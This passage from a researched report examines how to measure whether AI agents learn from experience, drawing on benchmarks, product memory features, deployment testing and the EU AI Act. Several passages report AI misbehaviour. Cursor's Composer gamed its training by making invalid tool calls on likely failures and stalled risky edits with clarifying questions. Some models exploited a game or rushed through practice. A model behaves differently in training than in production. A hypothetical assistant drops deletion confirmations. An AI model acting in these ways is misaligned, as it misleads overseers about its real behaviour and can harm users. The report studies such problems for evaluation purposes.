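Here $\pi$ is the share of proposed notes that are helpful, $G$ is their average gain and $L$ is the average loss from the others. The check accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of helpful notes and $\beta$ of harmful ones. Suppose 60% of notes raise the score by 4 points each and the rest lower it by 10. A check that accepts 90% of the helpful notes and 30% of the harmful ones yields 2.16 − 1.20 = +0.96 points per proposal. If it accepts 60% of the harmful notes, the result is 2.16 − 2.40 = −0.24. The check can still miss damage to kinds of task it doesn't test, which is why it accepted the boundary rule.

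Other work finds similar harm from written skills. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that skills developed for one professional role lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points when agents used them in another. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) cites benchmarks in which skills raised the average pass rate but made the agent fail some tasks. The paper uses controlled comparisons to trace those failures to the skills, since a weak agent might have failed anyway.

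Changing the model can also make old notes harmful. In *Skill Transfer* (2026), a skill written for a stronger agent cut GPT-5.4-mini's score on spreadsheet tasks from 48.0% to 39.5%, because it left out steps the weaker model needed. The same skill raised GPT-4.1-mini's score from 15.5% to 25.5%. A firm that moves its assistant to a cheaper model therefore needs to rerun its tests with the old notes loaded.

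Notes could weaken safety behaviour in the same way. If the coding assistant noted that asking for confirmation had slowed a job, it might stop asking before deleting files. A test of the model alone would miss this, so testers should also run the safety part of the set with the agent's notes loaded.

### Deletion that helps

A lower score isn't always harmful forgetting. After a firm moves to a new server, its assistant should stop using the old address. If a company trains a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, its score on weapons questions should fall. Before an update, testers can sort test items into those the system should keep and those it should drop, and then score each group separately.

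Suppose an assistant has 80 lessons to keep and 20 to drop. One version keeps 78 of the 80 but still uses 15 of the 20 obsolete ones. Another keeps 70 and uses only 2 obsolete ones. The first version remembers more lessons in total, 93 against 72, but 13 of the 21 extra lessons are ones it should have dropped. Which version is better depends on how much harm losing a useful lesson does compared with using an obsolete one.

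Some deletions need a stricter test. An outdated server address can stay in an archive as long as the assistant doesn't send releases there, but a customer's private data may have to be erased completely. If the data is in the weights, testers also have to try hints, such as a skill's name, because a hint can bring back what seemed lost when the model failed to answer ordinary questions.

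## Do agents improve with practice, and is the rate changing?

An agent that does better on its tenth attempt at a task than on its first may have learned from the attempts in between, or it may have been lucky. A newer model that beats an older one may learn faster, or it may just start from a higher score. The invented scores below separate these cases. Three agents each play the same game six times:

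| Agent | Game 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average, first three | Average, last three | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 11 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 11 |
| C | 4 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Agent A has the highest scores but doesn't improve. It may know similar games from training or have worked out a good plan from the rules. Agent B starts lowest and gains 1.6 points per game on average ((11 − 3) / 5). Agent C's best score rises from 4 to 9, but its last three games are no better than its first three.

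A best score tends to rise with the number of tries even when nothing carries over between them. If every score from 0 to 10 is equally likely in every game, the expected best of $n$ games is

$$\frac{10n}{n+1}$$

which is 5 for one game, 6.7 for two and 8.6 for six. The order of the scores tells us more. If B had learned nothing and the games were equally hard, its six scores could have come in any order, and the chance of a rise every time would be 1 in 720. To show that experience caused the rise, testers would still need a stateless run for comparison.

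### Thirty playthroughs of a board game

Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July. In this benchmark, agents repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a card-based game about exploring a wilderness and pursuing objectives. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, chose the game because it is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised it. It also needs little spatial reasoning, so weak vision shouldn't hold models back.

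The agents replay the game's five-day opening segment, which takes a person two to four hours, and can complete up to 21 objectives. They get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and the prompt encourages them to take notes. In the July tests they played 10 or 30 times, and only the last 20% of playthroughs counted, so they were free to experiment in the earlier ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed no clear improvement over 30 playthroughs. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player reached. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because their scores were higher from the start, like agent A's. Each model's result came from just one to three runs, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed.

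The agents' tactics help explain the flat scores. In this game, fatigue removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1 fatigue per round and got 7.7 rounds a day, closer to random play (3.5 fatigue and 5.3 rounds). They often rushed towards objectives without first dealing with the creatures and obstacles that caused the fatigue, and they kept doing this despite practice.

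The models also explored little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. There are 32 types of deck, based on the player's choice of background, specialty and role, and each model used its most common type in 50% to 100% of its practice games. Newer models explored less, if anything, since GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored games sooner. Better notes would not have fixed this, because an agent can't record how well a deck works if it never tries it.

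Epoch AI tested whether agents could at least use good advice by giving them a strategy guide based on an experienced player's knowledge. The guide added 2 to 3.5 objectives, which seemed modest for something close to an answer key. In a later correction, Epoch AI reported that a more detailed guide, with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions, had a larger effect, so the agents could follow good instructions better than the first result suggested. But the more a guide spells out, the less we can infer from its effect about whether an agent could use the kind of lessons it might write for itself.

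### The human baseline and the newer models

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that 15 people played the game under similar conditions between mid-July and mid-August. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, and their experience with the game varied. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Each could play ten games, with the last two counting, or declare in advance that they would stop sooner. Two dropped out early. The best human score so far is a perfect 21. The players came from the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, so their average may not match the general public's.

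Epoch AI also introduced a learning score for agents at the end of July:

$$\text{learning score} = \text{best of the last 2 games in a 10-game run} - \text{best of 2 games in a 2-game run}$$

In the two-game run, the agent knows it has no time to practise and must score as high as possible at once. Suppose it completes 6 and 8 objectives in that run, and 9 and 11 in the last two games of a ten-game run. Its learning score is the difference between the better game in each pair, 11 − 8 = 3. Because both results are the better of two games, neither run has more chances at a lucky score.

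People can't forget the game and start again, so their learning score is the best of their last two games minus the best of their first two. This could exaggerate human learning, because the players knew that their first games wouldn't count. But the transcripts showed people making an earnest effort from the start.

At the end of July, agents' learning scores were zero or negative. By October, the newest models were improving with practice. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when given ten games instead of two, and other frontier models achieved two to three more.

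The size of the change is less certain. The Opus 5.5 result comes from one of several experimental settings, and the highest of several results is partly luck. Epoch AI also changed the test in the meantime. In late August it revised the prompt to make it clearer that agents had to discover the objectives themselves, and in September it banned a card.

Scores also depend on when the harness compacts the context, replacing a long conversation with a shorter version. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when this happened at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of its context window. That is almost three objectives, as much as most models gained from practice in October. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower with the same change.

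More practice made little difference. Epoch AI tried 18 playthroughs instead of 10 and dropped the longer runs after repeated null results, although a person may need dozens of games to master Earthborne Rangers. Poor notes may be the reason. An outside audit by Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the ability it wants to measure. The scores therefore measure how well agents learn with little help, and a better harness might improve the same models' results.

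### Did GPT-6 Astra learn the game?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to a report summary on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page. It did this by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it skip much of the fatigue management and travel planning that the benchmark is meant to test. The best human player had also used the card. Earlier models had played it without discovering how powerful it could be.

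Whether this was learning depends on when Astra found the strategy. Agents can look up the cards before they play. If Astra built its first deck around the card after reading its text, it started with a strong strategy, like agent A. If it redesigned its deck after finding in practice that the card saved a lot of fatigue, it improved through experience, like agent B. A high share of perfect scores fits both explanations.

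The two-game run could help separate them. If Astra scored close to 21 there with the card allowed, it hardly needed practice. If it scored 10 there and reached 21 only after eight practice games, practice mattered a great deal. The notes from each game would also show when the strategy first appeared.

The public charts don't show whether agents improve with practice or whether the rate is changing. In September, Epoch AI stopped publishing its interactive charts of learning curves, learning scores, deck variety and the effect of the strategy guide, because they had become hard to keep updated and readable. It still analyses these results internally and plans to write articles about notable ones. The remaining charts rank models by final score or compare that score with release date, training compute and general capability, so a model that learns quickly can look the same as one that starts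 out strong.

Epoch AI has removed the card from the game and the reference files, and Astra's published score comes from a run without it. Several other frontier models scored about the same with and without the card, so their older results probably remain comparable. Removing the card also gives scores room to improve again. But finding a dominant strategy is a legitimate result of practice, and some good learners may go undetected if the test removes such strategies. New models will play both with and without the card, although only the scores without it will go on the leaderboard.

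Another new setup lets a lead agent send up to four subagents to play at the same time. This may help with exploration, because agents working alone tended to repeat the same strategies.

### EdgeBench and the twelve-hour learning curve

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues at ByteDance, 2026) studies improvement within a single long task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, office work, formal mathematics and games. Each supports at least 12 hours of work by an agent, and the human experts whose time the team recorded needed an average of 57.2 hours per task.

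The agent can run its own tests in a workspace and submit its work to a separate judge. The judge runs hidden tests and returns a score, an error message or a critique, depending on the task. The harness also scores the work at regular intervals without telling the agent.

Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on every task. These are the average scores out of 100:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours | Rise from hour 2 to hour 12 |
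|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Most of the differences between models were already there after two hours. Opus 4.8 led GLM-5.1 by 13.0 points then and by 13.9 points ten hours later. Its advantage came from what it already knew and what it learned early, but the scores don't show how much each contributed.

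#### What the curve means

The averages closely follow what Zhu and colleagues call a log-sigmoid curve, an S-shape when time is on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the best score reached by time $t$, $S_{\max}$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, and $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time when the score reaches half of that ceiling. A larger $\beta$ concentrates progress around $t_{\text{mid}}$.

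For example, with a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of two hours and $\beta = 1$, the score is 20 after one hour, 30 after two, 40 after four, 48 after eight and 51 after twelve. Doubling the time from one hour to two adds 10 points, and so does doubling it to four, but the next doubling adds only 8.

Zhu and colleagues explain the shape by treating each task as a network of small achievements, where each one the agent unlocks helps it reach others. If $x$ is the share of the achievable score that it has unlocked, then

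$$\frac{dx}{d\ln t} = \beta\,x(1-x)$$

Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on. It is fastest halfway through and slows again when little remains to unlock. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. Solving the equation gives the formula for $S(t)$.

The log-sigmoid curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the average scores. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line in logarithmic time did clearly worse, at 0.72. Progress was also smooth only in the averages. On individual tasks, agents had long plateaus, sudden jumps and setbacks.

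Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining scores to within one point. This is useful, but the models' scores rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12, so there was little change to predict.

The formula also starts every model at zero, before it has submitted anything. Part of the early rise therefore reflects the time an agent needs to produce a first answer, even if it learns nothing from feedback.

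#### Does learning speed double every three months?

To compare learning speeds, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly 7 out of 100 on average. They defined learning speed as the average gain over two hours. Similar starting scores remove the most obvious advantage of a stronger model.

Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between the releases of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, which works out to a doubling about every 74 days. The published doubling time of about three months comes from a trend line through the top two models at each date.

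This rate can't continue for long on the same test. A model that starts at 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points, so if it already gains 25 in two hours, the two-hour gain can double only once more. Measuring further improvement would then require harder tasks or a measure without a fixed ceiling.

Agents with similar first scores may also differ in what they know. One might submit a rough draft it already knows how to improve, while another submits the best work it can do. The first could then raise its score more without learning anything new.

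Zhu and colleagues checked whether newer models had made more attempts. Newer GPT models did submit more often, but newer models in other families did not. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. The number of attempts therefore doesn't explain the trend on its own. Better use of feedback and better prior knowledge could both have contributed.

#### Learning or repeated attempts?

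A best-so-far score can't fall, so a lucky attempt can raise it even if the agent hasn't learned anything. To control for this, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks under each of two conditions. In the first, it worked continuously and kept its files and feedback. In the second, it made six two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only the best counted.

The continuous run scored 43.0 and the separate attempts scored 36.1 in the same total time, so repeated tries can't account for the whole rise. But some of the 6.9-point advantage may have come from not having to redo work. An agent that builds a data pipeline in its first hour can use it for the next eleven, while one that restarts has to rebuild it each time. To isolate what the agent learned, testers could keep the files in both conditions but clear the notes and feedback history in one.

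One run shows how skill and repeated attempts can both contribute to a higher score. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct the published analysis of a gravitational wave, a ripple in space-time that two detectors had picked up. It made 224 submissions in 12 hours and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0, but only 27 submissions improved that score by at least a tenth of a point. This suggests trial and error, though the agent also used the judge's feedback to direct its attempts. When the feedback showed that it was weakest on the speed and separation of the two objects that produced the wave, it focused on that component and raised its score there from 64.2 to 89.0 with 17 submissions in about an hour.

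The amount of history an agent can keep also affects the curve. With a context window of one million tokens instead of 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher on 42 tasks after two hours and 4.4 points higher after 12 hours. The longer window raised scores throughout but did not speed up improvement after the first two hours.

### ARC-AGI-3 and what a harness carries forward

ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an agent learns the rules of an unfamiliar environment. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the environments. The benchmark scores agents on how many actions they use as well as the levels they complete, because the number of actions measures how much experience they needed.

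ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The scores below are for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
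|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

The model is the same in both columns. At low effort, preserving its earlier reasoning raised its score by about 80 points. Part of the difference may come from retention, since an agent that works out a rule but doesn't write it down has to work it out again. The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% don't show improvement with practice, because the conditions differ and neither run was practice for the other.

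In October, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that researchers had criticised Astra's top score for relying on software that rival developers can't use. That is a good reason to compare developers on the Standard harness, as ARC Prize does. The top score is still relevant to what Astra can do with its developer's memory features.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median only among those who finished each level. By this measure, Astra needed less experience than people did to solve a new environment. But the environments have fixed rules and clear goals, so lessons learned in them are more reliable than they would be in most jobs.

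The result measures efficiency within an environment, so it doesn't show whether Astra would keep improving over months of similar work. To find out, testers could give an agent a long series of environments and compare its efficiency on the last ones with a fresh copy's.

### Slay the Spire and robot practice

The newest results mostly show better performance without showing how much of it came from practice. SpireClimb, which Epoch AI introduced on 14 October, tests models on the card game Slay the Spire and its sequel. Frontier models could barely win a few months earlier, but they now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest.

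This is rapid progress between model releases, but the win rates alone don't show whether any model gets better from game to game. Prior knowledge may also affect the win rates. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (ndwang, 2026) describes the original Slay the Spire as one of the most popular independent games of the past decade, so models have probably read a lot about it. The sequel came out in March 2026 but kept the same basic structure, so knowledge of the original could also help models play it.

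A separate project, AgenticSTS, comes closer to testing practice on the sequel. The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports that the project's agent won 3 of 10 games without memory and 6 of 10 with a library of tactical skills. If the library had no effect, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time. People wrote some of the skills, so the comparison partly tests whether an agent can use advice. The result more relevant to practice is that agents that kept memories between games reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, compared with 2 to 4 for agents that didn't.

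In late November, the testing company Artificial Analysis released a benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model gets five practice runs per task and can save instructions for itself. It then faces scenes with different layouts and lighting, so repeating recorded movements may fail. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra.

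Scores from the same scenes without practice would show how much of this difference came from the five runs.

### Why the results can disagree

Epoch AI reported little evidence of learning on 1 July, and six days later Zhu and colleagues reported a precise law of learning. Both had tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure quite different kinds of improvement:

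| | EBR-bench | EdgeBench | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent does | Replays the opening of one game | Revises one piece of work | Solves an unfamiliar environment |
| What it can keep | Notes and compacted context | Files, feedback and context | Notes, or notes and hidden reasoning |
| What counts | Average of the last 20% of games in July; best of the last two since then | Best score so far | Levels completed and actions used |

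An agent that fixes a bug on EdgeBench keeps the fix because it is in the file, but EBR-bench restarts the game, so an agent that played one good round has to understand why it went well and do it again. EdgeBench's judge can also show which part of the work needs attention, while an EBR-bench agent has to work out which of its many decisions mattered.

The scoring rules widen the gap. A flat but noisy series of board-game scores would rise if plotted as the best score so far, as agent C's does. EdgeBench keeps an agent's earlier high score even if the agent breaks its work in the last hour, while EBR-bench gives a low score to an agent that plays both of its final games badly.

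The evidence that agents are learning faster comes mainly from the eightfold rise in two-hour gains on EdgeBench and the increase in EBR-bench learning scores between July and October. These results don't give a common rate, because the EBR-bench scores began at or below zero and a doubling time is meaningless for them. The EdgeBench trend covers 18 tasks and ends with models from spring 2026.

A stronger test would repeat the comparison between continuous work and fresh restarts for each new generation of models. Opus 4.8's advantage from continuous work was 6.9 points. If later models gained 10 and then 15 points on tasks that left enough room for improvement, experience would be helping them more. If the advantage stayed near 7 points while scores rose both with continuous work and with restarts, the newer models would mostly be starting from a higher level.

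## How could the four components be tracked in a system in use?

In a laboratory test, researchers choose the tasks, hold the model fixed and reset its memory whenever they like. A company that relies on an assistant every day has much less control, so it can't easily tell whether the assistant is learning.

### What laboratory tests leave out

Most tests are short. The longest task in Continual Learning Bench has 120 hands of poker, and EdgeBench runs for 12 hours. An assistant shared by 20 developers could handle more than 120 requests in a week and stay in use for another year. Some problems, such as a notes file too crowded to search well, may appear only after months.

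In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer. They say the user is the hardest part of the environment to simulate. Their colleague Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production.

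The model can change without the customer knowing. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European regulation think tank, describes a vendor replacing the model inside a hiring tool with a newer one, and providers randomly sending some users' requests to a version they are still testing. If a firm's assistant goes from 60% to 65% success between January and June, it may have learned from its work, or the vendor may have changed the model.

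Gabe Goodhart of IBM warns in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that a continuously learning model could behave differently for different users. So could a fixed model with private memories. Test results from one customer's assistant may therefore not apply to another's, even if the two started out identical.

### What the makers of learning products publish

ChatGPT updates its memory in the background through a process called dreaming, which combines information from many conversations without the user asking it to remember anything (Engadget, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*). OpenAI evaluates this memory on three abilities: carrying useful context forward, following preferences, and staying current as time passes. The first two are mostly retention, and the third is a form of knowledge updating.

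According to The Decoder, OpenAI's score for recalling facts rose from 41.5% in 2024 to 67.9% in 2025 and 82.8% in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. These large improvements are between successive versions of the product, so they don't show how well one user's memory works in its twelfth month compared with its first.

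Meta released its personal agent, Muse, in September 2026. Each person's agent and data sit on a dedicated virtual machine (Meta, *Introducing Muse*, 2026), and Muse can keep working on tasks in the background (Keverenge, *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, 2026). In October, Meta announced a model with "Active Memory", which carries important context across conversations and retrieves what the current task needs (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026).

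In Meta's internal tests, Muse used key context correctly in 90% of tasks with its new models, up from 76%, according to IT之家's *Meta 推出基于 Muse Wonder 训练的现有模型专用版本，主动记忆与专注能力下放* (2026). Meta also claimed a 2.4-fold reduction in forgetting key information, which may be the same result, since the failure rate fell from 24% to 10%. No outside group has tested these figures. They measure retention, in the form of failures to use stored information, and not whether new learning damaged an older ability.

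Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, turns the users' responses into rewards and updates all the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor could release up to 144 versions in a 30-day month.

When Jackson and colleagues compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They don't publish the results of the regression tests, so outsiders can't tell how much Composer forgets.

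Cursor describes two unwanted behaviors that Composer learned in training. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed the second problem because it was tracking how often Composer edited code. A test that only graded finished edits might have missed it, because the edits Composer still made could have been good.

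Trajectory, a start-up, retrains open models separately for each business customer. Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026) describes Trajectory's work with Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants. Trajectory looks for conversations that the assistant had to hand to a person and trains on them. But a fall in handovers wouldn't by itself show learning, because the assistant could also have become less likely to hand over conversations it can't resolve.

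More products may soon work this way. *Position* (2026) argues that agents should never stop learning if they still receive a measurable reward after release. Patel makes a commercial case in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's computing power goes to serving users, and that this currently does little to improve its models.

### Why a test before release isn't enough

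Suppose a developer gives an assistant 300 opportunities to delete files without permission, and it never does. If the test resembles real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the assistant would do so less than about 1% of the time. But that estimate applies only to the weights and stored state the developer tested, which are $(\theta_0, s_0)$ in the notation of the update rule, and customers may later be using $(\theta_{40}, s_{900})$.

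A learning system can change after release, so the version that needs testing may not exist yet when developers run their tests. An assistant that couldn't carry out a task at release may manage it after a user explains the missing step and the harness saves the explanation. It may also lose a safe habit that it had at release. Released models with fixed weights can surprise their developers too, for example when someone finds a better prompt, but the developers can still go back and test the same model.

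Testing each update helps, but small losses can add up. If a check allows any drop of less than 1 point, ten updates in a row could all pass and still lower a score by almost 10 points. The developer therefore needs to compare each version with the original release as well as with the version before it.

An update to one system can also make another worse. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds. If the vendor of the first system recalibrates it, the second may receive inputs outside the range it was validated on and may perform worse, even though it has not changed.

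Robotics research treats the same problem as one of showing again that a system is safe after an update. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that successful adaptation is not evidence that the updated system is still safe. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends updating the model offline, then testing new tasks, old tasks and safety constraints together before release. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), no current humanoid system can prevent other updates from damaging safety-critical skills. The paper proposes limits on each update and human-set boundaries on the whole process.

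A test before release is still worth doing, and it can include the update procedure. A developer can feed a copy of the system several months of recorded work, including bad advice and false corrections, and test it along the way. This shows what kinds of change the procedure tends to produce, though real users may teach the system something the recordings didn't contain.

### What the EU AI Act requires

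Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. This could make continual learning impractical, because every useful update might count as a substantial modification.

Article 43(4) therefore makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 43*). The provider must also have assessed the changes at that point (European Commission, *Recital 128*). CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment.

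For example, a provider of a hiring tool could plan to retrain it every month on new applications of the same kind. The documentation might commit the tool to an accuracy of at least 85% and a gap of no more than 3 points between demographic groups. If the gap later grew to 5 points, the tool would be outside the range the provider had assessed, and the provider would only know this if it had kept measuring.

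The exception is a limited safeguard. Providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, as CERRE notes, and a very broad definition could cover a lot of later change. General-purpose systems usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare with, so the firm's coding assistant would normally fall outside Article 43(4), even if it learned every day.

The rules for high-risk systems will apply from late 2027 or 2028. The Digital Omnibus, a July 2026 law, also amended Article 43. Its changes appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission's page still shows the article's earlier wording, so providers should check paragraph 4 in the amended law.

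### A procedure for measuring learning in use

A firm can track all four components by combining live records with regular tests on copies of its system. The table gives the purpose of each step:

| Step | What it measures | Confound it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a frozen copy | The reference for all four components | Changes in the model, tools or grader |
| Run matched tasks with and without accumulated state | Overall benefit of experience; retention when repeated later | Task difficulty and ability the model already had |
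| Insert dated facts and later corrections | Retention, then knowledge updating | Knowledge from pretraining and uncertainty about when a fact changed |
| Repeat a fixed ability test | Forgetting | Changes in the work that users request |
| Hold out unfamiliar tasks | Skill transfer | Memorised answers |
| Log every update and its cost | Which update changed any of the four | Extra computing and unrelated changes made at the same time |

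#### Keep a frozen copy

The copy should include the weights, harness, tools and stored state at release. With a hosted model, the firm needs a dated version that the vendor promises not to change. It can then separate the effects of a new model from those of new notes. Here is an invented result for the coding assistant on one set of tasks:

| | Without notes | With June notes |
|---|---|---|
| January model | 60% | 63% |
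| June model | 66% | 70% |

The assistant had no notes in January, so its score has risen by 10 points since then. The new model accounts for 6 of those points and the notes for 4. If the vendor has withdrawn the January model, the firm can still run the tests in the bottom row to measure the benefit of the notes.

If a system learns by updating its weights, the firm needs a copy from before the first update on deployment data. Comparing the current system with that copy may not isolate the effect of deployment data, because the vendor may have mixed those updates with other training. In that case, the vendor would have to train another version without the deployment data.

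#### Run matched tasks

Each month, the firm can take a random sample of recent requests and run them in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no harm. Running each request with and without the accumulated state, using the same model, tools and computing budget, measures the gain, as in Continual Learning Bench. The sample shouldn't include requests whose answers are already in the notes.

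*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* suggests three ways to switch off external memory. Letting an agent write notes but not read them tests whether reading matters. Letting it read old notes but not write new ones tests whether recent learning matters, and giving it an empty store tests how much the whole collection contributes. If the notes help in January but not in June, the firm can check the four stages of retention to find the failure.

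#### Insert facts, then correct them

The firm tells the assistant some invented facts on known dates, for example that a test project has the code name Heron. It tests whether the assistant remembers them the next day and again a month later, each time in a new session. The firm then announces that the name is now Plover. If the announcement comes on 1 May and the assistant last uses Heron on 9 May, outdated information has caused errors for eight days.

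A real server move can be used for the same purpose if the firm knows the date in advance. The firm should also include some facts that stay the same and a few false corrections. It should test the false corrections only on a copy of the assistant, because a false server address could do harm.

#### Test old abilities and new tasks

The fixed ability test uses the kind of test set described under forgetting, including tests of safety behaviour. The firm should also run it on the frozen copy each time, to rule out changes in the tools or grader as the cause of a change in score.

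The unfamiliar tasks have to be new each time. Developers could write them after the last update and include work from a department the assistant has never served. If the assistant does better on these tasks than the same model with no accumulated state, that is evidence of transfer.

#### Log every update

Each log entry should include the time, what prompted the update, what changed, the model version, and the resources needed to make and use the update. If scores fall in the third week of May, the firm can undo that week's updates one at a time and repeat the test. Undoing changes to the weights requires saved versions of the model.

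Differences in computing can change the conclusion. If notes raise success from 66% to 70% but also increase the text processed per task from 40,000 to 60,000 tokens, the firm should let the version without notes use 60,000 tokens too. That version might also reach 70% by checking its work more carefully, which would show that extra computing can produce the same gain without notes.

### How many tasks are enough?

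Small improvements take a surprising number of tasks to detect. Suppose the firm wants to detect a rise from 60% to 65%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. With different tasks in the two groups, the number needed in each is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,(0.24+0.2275)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}470$$

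where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% power. That is about 1,500 tasks per group, or nearly 3,000 runs. A rise from 60% to 75% would take only about 150 tasks per group, so a small firm can still detect large changes.

Running the same tasks under both conditions usually reduces the number. What matters then is $d$, the share of tasks on which the two runs disagree:

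$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-0.05^2)}{0.05^2}$$

If memory turns 10% of the tasks from failures into successes and 5% from successes into failures, then $d$ is 0.15 and the firm needs about 460 tasks, or 920 runs. If the two runs of a task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, $d$ is 0.47 and pairing them no longer reduces the number of tasks needed per condition.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but results from one customer tend to resemble each other because they share the same memory. If there are $m$ tasks from each customer and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, the required number grows by a factor of

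$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 20 tasks per customer and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. This raises the number of tasks from 1,470 to about 4,260, spread over 213 customers. Adding customers would help much more than adding tasks from the same few customers.

Detecting growth in the gain itself is even harder. Detecting a rise from a 5-point gain in January to a 10-point gain in June takes roughly twice as many paired tasks at each date as detecting one 5-point gain, because the 5-point difference is between two uncertain gains. A firm that tests every week at a 5% threshold should also expect two or three false alarms a year on each measure, even if nothing changes.

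### Privacy

The most realistic tests use people's real requests and memories, which may contain source code, health details or private messages. A vendor could run the tests inside each customer's environment and collect only the scores. But this makes errors harder to investigate, and an average over two or three users can still reveal something about one of them.

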